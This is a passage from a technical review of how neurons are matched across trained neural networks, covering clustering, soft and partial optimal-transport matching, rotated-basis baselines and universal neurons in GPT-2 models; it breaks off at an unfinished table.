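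Two networks may have learned the same features even if a fully converged map between them has a high error. A network may encode more features than it has neurons by having each neuron represent a mixture of several, which is called superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, analysed two layers that encode the same features in different mixtures. Suppose both layers encode the same n uncorrelated features of equal variance, and each layer has m neurons whose mixtures are random and independent of the other layer's. The first layer's neurons then span only m dimensions of the n-dimensional feature space, so a linear map from them explains on average m/n of the variance of a neuron in the second layer. With 256 neurons and 1,024 features, that is a quarter of the variance. The mixtures in trained networks may be more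 similar than this, which would improve the prediction.

### Grouping neurons by their prediction weights

If a few neurons in one network predict a few in the other, the neurons should fall into small groups that span similar subspaces. Li and colleagues looked for such groups in conv1 with hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which builds large groups out of small ones. They arranged the weights in a matrix covering both networks,

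B = [ I W ; Wᵀ I ],

where the semicolon separates the upper and lower halves. Two different neurons of the same network have an entry of zero, and two neurons of different networks have their prediction weight. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Find the largest entry off the diagonal and join the two neurons into a group.
2. Take the weight between a group and any other neuron or group to be the average over all pairs with one member in each.
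3. Join whichever two have the largest weight between them, and repeat until a single group remains.

For the 192 conv1 neurons of two networks, this takes 191 joins and produces a tree. Most of the smallest groups contain one neuron from each network, largely because the method starts with a weight of zero between neurons of the same network. The groups slightly higher up are more informative. Li and colleagues show two that each contain four neurons from each network, and describe them as four-dimensional subspaces. They don't report how accurately the four neurons from one network reproduce the four from the other.

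The procedure is greedy and never undoes a join, so a tiny change in one weight can rearrange all the smallest groups. Suppose x₁ has weights of 0.81 and 0.80 with y₁ and y₂, and x₂ has weights of 0.80 and 0.10 with them. The procedure first joins x₁ with y₁. If the 0.81 were 0.79 instead, it would form the pairs x₁y₂ and x₂y₁. Changing λ alters every weight. Near-duplicate neurons make the groups even more sensitive, because the penalty barely changes when weight shifts from one duplicate to another.

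### Grouping neurons by correlation

The other method, spectral clustering, uses correlations between neurons instead of predictions. Li and colleagues already used it in the workshop version of their paper, presented in December 2015, before they added sparse prediction. They treated all neurons in both layers as points in a graph and linked two neurons, from the same network or different ones, if their correlation exceeded a threshold (0.2 in the conv2 example). The aim is to divide the graph into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

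Let C be the matrix of link strengths and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The method uses the Laplacian matrix L = D − C. If we give each neuron j a number f_j, then

fᵀLf = ½ Σ c_jk (f_j − f_k)²,

which is small when strongly linked neurons have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the assignments that keep this sum lowest. If the graph consisted of k groups with no links between them, L would have k eigenvalues of zero, and their eigenvectors could be chosen to be constant within each group. In a real layer this holds only roughly. The first k eigenvectors give each neuron k coordinates, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the neurons by these coordinates. It starts from k random centres, assigns every neuron to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats.

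Li and colleagues set k to 40 for conv1 and 100 for the other layers, then split any group that was too large. This gave 43 groups in conv1 and between 113 and 155 in each of the other layers, averaging four to six neurons per group. One conv1 group contains diagonal-edge detectors from both networks, and other groups respond to patches of colour. In conv2, three neurons from each network respond to red and magenta objects.

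Some groups contain neurons from only one network. Li and colleagues end their plots for conv3 to conv5 after 100 groups to leave these out, which suggests there are at least 30 such groups in conv3, 55 in conv4 and 31 in conv5. Conv4 also has the fewest neurons with a one-to-one partner.

However, correlation does not reliably show which neurons can represent each other. The earlier vector (2, 3, 5) is an exact combination of p and q, but its correlation with p is only 0.19. A threshold of 0.2 would remove its link to p, and since p and q correlate negatively, p would probably end up outside the group. Spectral clustering is better at finding similar neurons than complementary ones.

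### Local and distributed codes

Li and colleagues used their results to address an old debate about whether networks represent information locally, in single neurons, or spread it over many. They distinguish three cases:

- In a local code, neurons match well one to one. Each is important or independent enough for different networks to learn it again.
- In a slightly distributed code, a neuron has no good single match, but a few neurons of the other network predict it well.
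- In a fully distributed code, prediction requires a dense map. The individual neurons are then just one arbitrary set of axes for a large subspace.

They conclude that the first two layers use a mix of local and slightly distributed codes. Their closing summary doesn't limit this claim to those layers, but the sparse predictions don't support extending it to conv3, conv4 or conv5.

"Local" here refers to recurrence across networks, whereas in the older debate a local code usually means one neuron for one concept.

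Superposition is one possible explanation for slightly distributed codes. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, consider a network whose neurons each encode one feature and another whose neurons each mix n uncorrelated features equally. A mixed neuron correlates at only 1/√n with its best partner in the first network (0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four), but n neurons from that network together predict it perfectly. In the other direction, isolating one feature may take many mixed neurons, if it is possible at all, so the number of predictors needed can depend on the direction of prediction.

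Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved that under certain conditions every neuron encodes exactly one underlying variable. In their model, the class label determines how the variables are distributed, the layer has as many neurons as there are variables, activations cannot be negative, and training favours small activations. If two networks met these conditions, their neurons would match one to one, apart from order and scale. With fewer neurons than variables, the best encoding is generally not linear in the variables, so there may be no accurate linear map between two such networks.

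It is harder to tell whether Li and colleagues' groups reveal the structure of a real layer, because the groups depend on the penalty, the correlation threshold, the number of clusters and the order of the joins. Wang and colleagues, who include one of the original authors, call the approach "somewhat heuristic", especially where it goes beyond one-to-one mappings. They instead define two groups as matching when every neuron in either group can be approximated, within a chosen error, by a linear combination of the neurons in the other. The error must still be chosen, but the largest pair of matching groups is then unique.

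## Matching layers of different width and leaving neurons unmatched

Replacing single partners with linear combinations is one way around the limits of one-to-one matching, and another is to relax the pairing rules while still comparing individual neurons. One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width and gives every neuron a partner, however poor the match. Khosla and Williams removed the equal-width requirement with soft matching, which lets a neuron divide its weight among several partners. In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) allowed some neurons to go without a partner.

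### Soft matching as a transport problem

Soft matching comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material between places at the lowest total cost. Khosla and Williams picture the neurons of one layer as warehouses that send material and those of the other as warehouses that receive it. Each of the N_x neurons in the first layer holds 1/N_x of the material, and each of the N_y neurons in the second must receive 1/N_y, so both totals are 1. A plan P specifies the amount P_ij that goes from neuron i to neuron j. It must satisfy

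P_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j P_ij = 1/N_x for every i, and Σ_i P_ij = 1/N_y for every j.

Moving one unit from neuron i to neuron j costs the squared distance between their activation vectors, x_i and y_j, so moving material between similar neurons is cheap. The soft matching distance is the square root of the lowest total cost that any valid plan achieves:

d(X, Y) = √(min Σ P_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖²).

The match can also be scored by correlation. If every activation vector is centred and scaled to length 1, the dot product of two vectors is their correlation c_ij. The correlation score is the largest value of Σ P_ij c_ij over all valid plans. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2c_ij, and the plan moves one unit in total, so d² equals 2 minus twice the score. The plan that maximizes the score therefore also minimizes the distance.

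Suppose one layer has two neurons and the other has three. The table gives their correlations and, in brackets, the amounts that the best plan moves.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 (1/3) | 0.6 (1/6) | 0.1 (0) | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 0.2 (0) | 0.5 (1/6) | 0.8 (1/3) | 1/2 |
| Total received | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Neuron x₁ fills y₁ and sends its remaining weight to y₂, which gets its other half from x₂. The score is 0.9/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.5/6 + 0.8/3 = 0.75. Semi-matching gives 0.85 starting from the first layer and 0.77 starting from the second. The soft matching score can never exceed either semi-matching score, because semi-matching lets every neuron send all its weight to its best partner, while soft matching allows this only if the partner has room.

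The score can be negative, although Khosla and Williams describe it as lying between zero and one. For example, two layers of one neuron each, with a correlation of −0.5, score −0.5. In wide layers, there are usually enough positive correlations that this doesn't matter.

### Equal widths give back one-to-one matching

When both layers have N neurons, each neuron in the first layer sends 1/N of the material and each neuron in the second receives 1/N. A plan may split a neuron's material among several partners, but this never lowers the cost below that of the best one-to-one pairing. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron in the first sends 70% of its material to one partner and 30% to the other. This plan is a mixture of the two possible one-to-one pairings, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Its cost is the average of their costs with the same weights, so at least one of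 the pairings has a cost no higher than the split plan's.

This argument holds for any N because, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every valid plan between layers of equal width is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) use the theorem in *Computational Optimal Transport* to prove that at least one of the best plans is always a one-to-one pairing. For equal widths, the soft matching score is therefore the average correlation under one-to-one matching, and the distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √N.

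When the layers have different widths, the method compares the proportion of each kind of neuron in each layer. A layer with one neuron p and one neuron q is at distance zero from a layer with two copies of each. But if the second layer contains p twice and q once, p makes up two thirds of that layer and half of the first, so one sixth of the weight must move from q to p. The squared distance is then ‖p − q‖²/6, even though both layers contain the same two kinds of neuron.

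### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

The distance is symmetric because reversing a plan does not change its cost. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z), so two layers that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

The proof joins two plans end to end. Let P be the best plan from X to Y and Q the best from Y to Z. When material from neuron i of X arrives at neuron j of Y, send it on to the neurons of Z in the same proportions in which Q empties neuron j. The amount that travels from i to k is then

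S_ik = N_y Σ_j P_ij Q_jk.

Summing S over k gives 1/N_x, and summing it over i gives 1/N_z, so S is a valid plan from X to Z. On each route, the straight-line distance from i to k is at most the distance from i to j plus the distance from j to k. Peyré and Cuturi then use Minkowski's inequality to extend this from single routes to the root of the average squared distance. This root is no larger for the best plan from X to Z than for S, so the triangle inequality holds. Without the square root, it can fail. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which is more than the sum of the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, 1 + 1.

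### Why semi-matching favours wide layers

Semi-matching lacks this guarantee, as Khosla and Williams show with three small networks. X and Y have three neurons each, and no stimulus activates neurons in both. Z has six neurons, one corresponding to each neuron in X and Y. They scale the activation vectors to length 1 without centring them, so neurons that never respond together score exactly 0.

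| Pair | Semi-matching from the first | Semi-matching from the second | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Z | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y and Z | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Semi-matching finds a perfect partner in Z for every neuron in X and every neuron in Y, even though X and Y share nothing. Perfect matches to the same layer therefore don't show that two layers are alike. Under soft matching, each neuron in X has a mass of 1/3, but its counterpart in Z can receive only 1/6. The other half of X's mass has to go to the counterparts of Y's neurons, where it adds nothing to the score, so the score is 0.5.

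Khosla and Williams also consider rectangular matching, which pairs each neuron in the narrower layer with a different neuron in the wider one and ignores the rest. Like semi-matching, it gives a score of 1 both for X and Z and for Y and Z.

Whether this is a bias depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know whether Z contains every neuron in X, semi-matching from X correctly shows that it does. Longon and colleagues consider it useful that neurons in the larger system can stay unmatched. The high score is misleading if someone reads it as a measure of how similar the two layers are.

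Width also inflates the score by chance, because the best of many noisy correlations tends to be higher than the best of a few. Longon and colleagues guard against this by choosing each neuron's partner on one set of stimuli and measuring the correlation on another, but the asymmetry between the two directions remains.

### Comparing models with other models and with brains

Soft matching can compare systems of unrelated sizes. Khosla and Williams compared four image models with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Linear prediction ranked the models similarly in three parts of the visual system. With soft matching, all the models fit the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, better than the other two parts, and convolutional networks fit it better than transformers did.

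In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity measures can distinguish families of models. They used 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet but with different architectures and training methods. For each measure they calculated d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities.

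| Measure | What it compares or allows | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Differences between pairs of inputs | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | Pairing of neurons | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Any linear map | 2.09 |

Among the three measures that map one layer onto the other, the stricter ones separate the families better. Representational similarity analysis separates them even better without pairing any neurons, so a high d′ is not evidence that individual neurons correspond. To test whether they do, researchers compare the soft matching score before and after rotating one of the layers.

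### Moving only part of the material

Soft matching still has to move everything, so even a neuron that responds at random receives partners. Partial soft matching moves only a fraction s of the material, and the constraints become

Σ_j P_ij ≤ 1/N_x, Σ_i P_ij ≤ 1/N_y, and Σ_ij P_ij = s.

An ordinary transport algorithm can solve this problem if we add dummy neurons to receive the unmatched mass. Kapoor and colleagues score the result by the average correlation over the mass matched between real neurons.

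In the earlier example with three neurons in each layer, partial matching with s = 2/3 keeps the pairs x₁ with y₁ and x₃ with y₂, which have an average correlation of 0.8, and leaves out the poor pair of x₂ and y₃. Being unmatched, like having a poor one-to-one partner, doesn't mean x₂ is unique to its network, since it still resembles y₁.

### Finding the elbow

The method needs a value for s, but usually nobody knows in advance how many neurons correspond. Kapoor and colleagues calculate the lowest cost for a series of values of s and choose the value where the cost curve bends most sharply. Suppose two layers have five neurons each, the best pairs cost 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0 per unit, and each pair carries 0.2 of the material. The curve bends most sharply at s = 0.6, where the cost per unit jumps from 0.1 to 0.7, so the method matches three pairs and leaves two neurons in each layer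 unmatched.

| s | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Bend | – | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 | – |

The bend at each point is the previous cost plus the next cost, minus twice the current cost. It is largest at s = 0.6, where the good pairs run out.

This rule works well when there is a clear gap between good and bad pairs. If the quality of the pairs declines gradually, the curve has no real elbow and numerical noise determines the choice. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the rule then often selects a value near one end of the range. They advise looking at the curve, and suggest the area under it as an alternative summary. Pair quality could plausibly decline gradually in trained networks, since Li and colleagues found a wide range of correlations even in the first layer.

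Kapoor and colleagues tested the rule on two simulated layers of 120 and 190 neurons. Each layer contains 100 signal neurons, which correspond in pairs across the layers, and the rest are pure noise. The rule set s to 90/190, or 0.47. The true pairs could have carried up to 100/190, or 0.53, since each neuron in the wider layer can receive only 1/190. The rule therefore excluded the noise but also left out some of the signal. The example also shows that s is not simply the share of neurons with a partner, since that share is 83% in the narrower layer and 53% in the wider one.

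Brain scans are a harder test because anatomy partly reveals the correct matches. Kapoor and colleagues took two visual areas at a time, matched one person's voxels (small volumes of tissue) with another's, and counted how many matched voxels came from the same area. In one of the 15 comparisons, partial matching raised this share from 83% to 97%, but kept only 42% of the voxels. In 11 comparisons it kept at least 95% of them, and in ten of those the share rose by one percentage point or less. With the stricter of two thresholds, discarding voxels with unreliable responses beat partial matching in eight of the 15 comparisons.

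### Choosing the right model in a simulation

In a second simulation, Kapoor and colleagues asked which of two models is closer to a reference layer of 100 neurons. Model A has counterparts of all 100, plus 60 noise neurons. Model B has 100 neurons, 80 of which have counterparts in the reference layer.

| | Neurons with a counterpart | Other neurons | Soft matching score | Partial soft matching score |
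|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 60 | 0.339 | 0.715 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 0.415 | 0.645 |

Partial matching ranks A above B, which Kapoor and colleagues regard as correct because A preserves more of the reference neurons. Full soft matching ranks B above A because of the layers' widths. The true pairs can carry 80% of the material for B but only 100/160, or 62.5%, for A, and the rest has to go to poor partners.

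Calling B the wrong choice assumes that A's extra neurons are meaningless, as they are in this simulation and as dead channels in a brain recording would be. In a trained network, the extra neurons may encode features that the other network never learned, in which case a lower score for A would correctly reflect a real difference.

The partial score has the opposite weakness. It averages only over the material that moved, so it does not measure how much of the two layers matches and is informative only together with s. If ten of 100 neurons had exact counterparts and the rest had none, the score at s = 0.1 would be a perfect 1.

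### Ranking the neurons of two ResNets

Kapoor and colleagues then applied partial matching to two ResNet-18 image networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. They wanted to rank the neurons in an early, a middle and a late layer by how well they match, and compared three methods:

- Brute force removes each neuron in turn, recomputes the soft matching, discards the neuron whose removal helps most, and repeats.
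- The correlation method computes one full soft matching, uses its plan to predict each neuron from its partners, and ranks the neurons by the correlation between prediction and response.
- Partial matching lowers s and observes which neurons drop out.

Removing the neurons that partial matching ranked lowest improved the alignment almost exactly as much as brute force did. The correlation method did much worse. Kapoor and colleagues explain that it ignores how the pairs depend on each other. The full plan has already forced every neuron into a pair, and removing some neurons would free their partners to pair with others.

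The agreement with brute force is not very surprising, because both methods seek the highest total correlation. For two layers of n neurons, partial matching with s = k/n finds the k pairs with the highest total, where no two pairs share a neuron. Brute force removes one neuron at a time and never restores one, so it can at most equal that total. The agreement therefore validates the shortcut but cannot show that the paired neurons are true counterparts.

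One partial matching takes time proportional to about n³ log n, which is much faster than brute force. Kapoor and colleagues put brute force at n⁴ log n, but that covers testing every neuron only once. Their procedure repeats the test after each removal, which adds roughly another factor of n. Ranking all the neurons by partial matching requires many values of s, but finding only the best or worst 10% requires just one.

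### What matched and unmatched neurons respond to

Images designed to excite particular neurons give more independent evidence. Kapoor and colleagues adjusted an image step by step to make one channel of the trained network respond as strongly as possible at the centre of its grid. They applied small random shifts and crops and penalised abrupt changes between pixels, which kept the result from depending on meaningless detail. They did this for pairs from the best-matched 10% of neurons and from the worst-matched 10%.

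The well-matched pairs produced nearly identical images, and the poorly matched pairs produced clearly different ones. These synthetic images look unlike the photographs Kapoor and colleagues used for the matching, so the similarity suggests that the well-matched neurons compute much the same thing and do not just agree on ImageNet. However, the evidence is limited to example images from two layers, with no numerical comparison, and it leaves out the 80% of neurons between the best and worst matched.

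### Losing the triangle inequality

When some neurons are left unmatched, the result is no longer a true distance because it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose layer X has neurons p, q and r, layer Y has p, q and t, and layer Z has p, u and t. With s = 2/3, X and Y are at distance zero because they share p and q, and so are Y and Z because they share p and t. But X and Z share only p, so their distance is greater than zero. *Robust Alignment via Partial Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2025) gives a similar counterexample for a related measure. In practice, clustering many networks by partial distances could group two very different ones because both resemble a third.

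*A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions* (Raghvendra, Shirzadian and Zhang, 2024) restores the triangle inequality. Its distance is the smallest ε for which a plan can leave a fraction ε of the material unmatched and move the rest at a transport cost of at most kε, for a constant k. With k = 0, only exact matches count. X and Y are then 1/3 apart, as are Y and Z, and X and Z are 2/3 apart, which satisfies the inequality. The unmatched fraction is also determined automatically, but the user has to choose k instead. Kapoor and colleagues mention this distance as a possible extension but did not use it in their experiments.

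### Matching neurons and layers together

All these methods assume that we already know which layers to compare. For networks of different depth, researchers often compare each layer in one network with every layer in the other and keep the best match, which can match one layer many times and ignore others. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, instead apply transport twice. They first compute a soft matching cost for every pair of layers. They then use these costs in a second transport problem between layers, where each of the L layers in one network sends 1/L of the material and each of the M layers in the other receives 1/M.

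Shah and Khosla used the resulting plans to predict one network's activations from the other's on new inputs. For two Llama-3.2 language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.558, compared with 0.505 when they paired each layer only with its best match. The plans also paired early layers with early layers and late layers with late layers, although the method does not require this.

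The higher score seems to come from combining several layers in one prediction rather than from better layer correspondences. Shuffling the correspondences still gave 0.510, and using only the strongest partner from the two-level plan gave 0.502. In the other five comparisons of language models, using only the strongest partner also reduced accuracy, each time to below that of the simple best-match method.

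For image transformers, the two-level method beat best matching in only five of ten comparisons. Allowing rotations raised its scores in all ten, but a rotation mixes the neurons, so the higher scores no longer measure how well individual neurons match. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it must solve a neuron-level problem for every pair of layers.

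## Whether neurons match better than chance

Every matching method returns a score, even when the two layers have nothing in common. An average correlation of 0.5 is evidence of real matches only if neurons without real counterparts would score lower under the same procedure.

### How unrelated neurons get good scores

Choosing each neuron's partner from hundreds or thousands of candidates inflates the match score by chance. If 4,096 candidates respond at random to 1,000 images, the best of them typically correlates with a given neuron at about 0.11. With 50,000 images, the best correlation falls to about 0.016.

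More data doesn't rule out chance matches when two layers share their geometry. The activations in a trained layer usually vary much more along some directions than others. One strong direction might track image brightness. If two networks have the same few strong directions, any axis in one layer will overlap a good deal with some axis in the other. Suppose two layers share k equally strong directions, and each of the second layer's 512 neurons is a random mixture of them. How strongly a neuron in the first layer correlates with its best match then depends heavily on k.

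| Strong directions shared by the layers | Typical best correlation among 512 random mixtures |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.81 |

So a correlation of 0.8 is possible even if no neuron recurs across the networks. Testing whether the neurons themselves match requires a baseline that keeps the shared geometry but scrambles the neurons.

### The rotated-basis baseline

A random rotation does exactly this. The procedure for two layers X and Y is:

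1. Find the best pairing of the neurons in X with those in Y and record its score. This is the native score.
2. Fill a square matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution and apply a QR decomposition, which produces a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Done properly, this makes every rotation equally likely.
3. Replace X with XQ.
4. Search for the best pairing again from scratch and record the rotated score.

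Khosla and Williams use the comparison to decide between two hypotheses. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, networks converge on similar geometry but their axes are randomly rotated, so the native score should look like a typical rotated score. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, networks also converge on similar neurons, so the native score should be higher. In that case, researchers call the neurons' directions privileged axes.

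Two identical layers, each with two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, have a native score of 1. If we rotate one layer by 45°, each new axis is an equal mixture of both neurons and correlates at 0.71 with its best match in the other layer. In this example, a raw score of 0.71 would therefore not be evidence that the neurons match.

The rotated score also depends on the neurons' scales, which normally don't affect correlation. Suppose the first neuron's activations vary ten times as much as the second's. After a 45° turn, both new axes consist almost entirely of the first neuron, and one of them has to pair with the second neuron at a correlation of only 0.10. The average correlation is then 0.55, rather than the 0.71 obtained with equal scales, although the neurons respond to the same things. In a ReLU network, this difference in scale need not affect the output. The size of the drop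 after rotation is therefore harder to interpret than its existence. Giving all neurons equal variance before the rotation would avoid the problem.

### Turning the axes gradually

A single random rotation compares only two sets of axes. Khosla and Williams also tried the ones in between, using fractional powers of the rotation matrix:

Q^α = exp(α log Q), for α from 0 to 1,

where exp and log are the matrix versions of these functions. At α = 0 nothing turns, and at α = 1 the layer has made the full rotation. Any rotation in many dimensions splits into separate rotations within planes, and Q^α turns each plane by a fraction α of its full angle. In the two-neuron example, α = 0.5 means a turn of 22.5° and a score of 0.92, between the native 1 and the fully rotated 0.71. If the native axes are special, the score should fall steadily as α grows. If they are arbitrary, it should show no trend.

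Khosla and Williams measured the soft matching score for an early and a late layer of convolutional networks trained on small photographs. For two ResNet20 networks trained from different seeds, the score in both layers was highest in the native basis and fell gradually as they rotated away from it. They found the same pattern when they compared a ResNet20 with a VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes instead of ten. So the match between neurons doesn't depend on the networks having the same design or labels. Khosla and Williams conclude that the axes agree more than chance predicts, though they are far from identical.

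The effect is visible in the first-layer filters of a trained AlexNet. Many of the 64 filters are clear edge detectors, but when Khosla and Williams rotated the filters at random, hardly any sign of edge detection remained.

### Native and rotated scores in larger vision models

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor and colleagues applied the baseline to pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. For each layer, they found the best linear map, the best rotation and the best reordering of neurons from one network to the other, then correlated the mapped responses with the other network's actual responses.

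As expected, linear maps scored highest and reorderings, the strictest of the three, scored lowest. Linear maps did only slightly better than rotations, so the two networks' layers have nearly the same geometry, apart from a rotation. Raw neuron matching can look better than it should in this situation. Reorderings scored clearly lower than rotations but still reached 0.8 in some layers.

Kapoor and colleagues then rotated one network in each pair and matched the neurons again. The table gives the range of scores across all convolutional layers. The layers with the lowest and highest scores may differ between columns, so the columns can't be subtracted from each other.

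| Network | Native score | Rotated score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202–0.721 | 0.154–0.581 | 10–202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.225–0.791 | 0.143–0.739 | 3–181% |
| VGG16 | 0.288–0.746 | 0.181–0.599 | 22–81% |
| VGG19 | 0.292–0.799 | 0.171–0.562 | 42–90% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the differences as drops in alignment, but a score can't drop by 202% and stay positive. The percentages make sense if they measure how much higher the native score is than the rotated score. A difference of 202% then means the native score is about three times the rotated score.

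Every layer of every network scored higher in its native basis than after rotation, which is good evidence for privileged axes. But the rotated scores are high too and can reach 0.581 in a ResNet18 layer, so much of the raw score in some layers comes from shared geometry. In at least one layer of ResNet50, the native basis's advantage was under 3%.

The effect was weaker in networks trained on CIFAR-100. The real neurons' largest advantage in any layer was 64%, and in at least one ResNet50 layer the rotated neurons matched about 3% better than the real ones. The axes also mattered less when Kapoor and colleagues trained a pair of ResNet50 networks on ImageNet without labels, using momentum contrast. Rotation lowered the pair's average score by about 15%.

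For vision transformers, rotation made no detectable difference. However, Kapoor and colleagues examined only the class token, a vector that gathers information about the whole image. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and no nonlinearity acts on its entries one by one, as ReLU does on the channels of a convolutional network. The result therefore leaves open whether the hidden neurons inside the transformer's layers have privileged axes.

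Kapoor and colleagues connect their results with a 2024 study by Khosla, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher, who reported privileged axes in brains and in the second-to-last layer of trained networks. Kapoor and colleagues' own comparison of four people's brain scans also suggests privileged axes, because soft matching of voxels scored almost as high as the best rotation.

### Why matching gets worse with depth

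Kapoor and colleagues found that, in all four convolutional designs, alignment was best in the earliest layers and tended to decline in later ones, whichever kind of map they used. In Li and colleagues' AlexNets, however, conv4 was the worst-matched layer, and conv5 matched better.

Li and colleagues counted neurons above a threshold, while Kapoor and colleagues averaged correlations. This difference can't explain the recovery in conv5, because Li and colleagues wrote that the average correlation was high there too. The choice of positions might matter more. Li and colleagues counted every position, so two channels scored well if they responded at the same places within an image. Kapoor and colleagues used the central position, which makes the score depend on whether the channels respond to the same images. They found the same trend with a random position, but that doesn't test what happens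 when all positions count.

The networks may be the most likely explanation. An AlexNet has only five convolutional layers, and Li and colleagues reported detailed results for a single pair of networks, so one unusual layer can change the shape of the curve. Running both procedures on the same pair of AlexNets would show whether the method or the network is responsible.

Li and colleagues also had no rotated baseline, so their results can't distinguish between neurons that match less well and layers whose geometry gives fewer easy matches. Kapoor and colleagues' table suggests that this distinction matters. In ResNet18, the worst-matched layer has a native score of 0.202. No rotated score is below 0.154, so the native axes' advantage there is at most 31%. The layer with the threefold advantage must have a rotated score of 0.24 or less, because no native score exceeds 0.721. Rotated neurons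 match poorly in that layer, yet its real neurons have the largest advantage over the baseline, so a low raw score does not mean that the axes are arbitrary.

Deeper neurons might also match worse because of superposition, if different networks mix the same features differently. To test this, Longon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of ResNet50 networks and pairs of vision transformers. A sparse autoencoder re-describes a layer's activations using more units than the layer has neurons, with few active at once, in the hope that each unit represents one feature. In a deep ResNet50 layer, these units matched better across networks than the neurons did, but in an intermediate layer they matched worse. In the transformers, they matched better at both depths, with a larger gain in the deeper layer.

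This fits the idea that deep layers share features that their neurons obscure. But Longon and colleagues don't know the true features of these networks, and they acknowledge that the autoencoders may be constructing new features instead of separating existing ones. They also tested small artificial networks, where they knew all 64 features. With 32 neurons per network, the networks from two seeds represented nearly all the features but arranged them differently, and the autoencoder units matched much better than the neurons. With eight neurons, the units matched worse, possibly because the two networks had few features in common.

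### Early training and unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues also followed the networks through their first ten epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Most of the alignment was present after one epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The pattern held when the networks were trained without labels, and when partly trained networks were compared with a fully trained one. They conclude that image statistics and network design do more to align representations than the final solution to the task does.

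Kapoor and colleagues used only the rotation score for these experiments. It measures when the networks' geometry becomes similar, but individual neurons could line up later. One epoch of ImageNet is more than a million images, and they do not establish when within it the alignment appears. They add that their measures could be missing later changes. Even untrained networks align well in the earliest layers, so training could add little alignment there.

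They then tested the trained networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. Early layers stayed about as similar across networks as they were on ordinary photographs, but deeper layers diverged. The deeper layers aligned better on the image sets that the networks classified more accurately. These are again rotation scores, but they limit neuron matching, since neurons can't match better than the best rotation allows on the same images. If the rotation score for two deep layers falls far enough on unfamiliar images, their neurons must also match less well.

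### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Each layer of a transformer language model generally contains a block of ordinary neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in each of the other four, regardless of layer. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 MLP neurons, so comparing two models involves nearly ten billion pairs.

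For each neuron i in the first model, they recorded its highest correlation with any neuron in another model m, then its highest correlation with any neuron in a randomly mixed version of m's layers. The excess correlation is the average difference over the other models:

excess_i = (1/4) Σ_m [max_j ρ(i, j in m) − max_j ρ(i, j in mixed m)].

A neuron whose best matches average 0.75, compared with 0.20 in the mixed layers, has an excess of 0.55. Both averages use the best match among the same number of candidates, so subtracting one from the other largely removes the advantage of having many candidates.

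Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a matrix of random normal numbers. This is only approximately a rotation, because the new axes vary in length and aren't exactly perpendicular. The difference should matter little, since each axis still points in a random direction, as it would after a true rotation, and correlation doesn't depend on an axis's length.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, but it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These shares are not comparable with Li and colleagues' because a neuron with a raw correlation of 0.6 and a baseline of 0.2 would count as matched for Li and colleagues, but its excess correlation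 of 0.4 would be too low for Gurnee and colleagues.

The neurons that do match tend to match in every model compared. On average, a universal neuron's best correlation was only about 0.1 higher in the model where it matched best than in the model where it matched worst. A neuron's best match also tended to be at a similar depth, although the search covered all layers.

Universal neurons usually have large weights. They are silent most of the time and occasionally respond very strongly, as we would expect from neurons that detect one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families:

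| Family | What the neuron does | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
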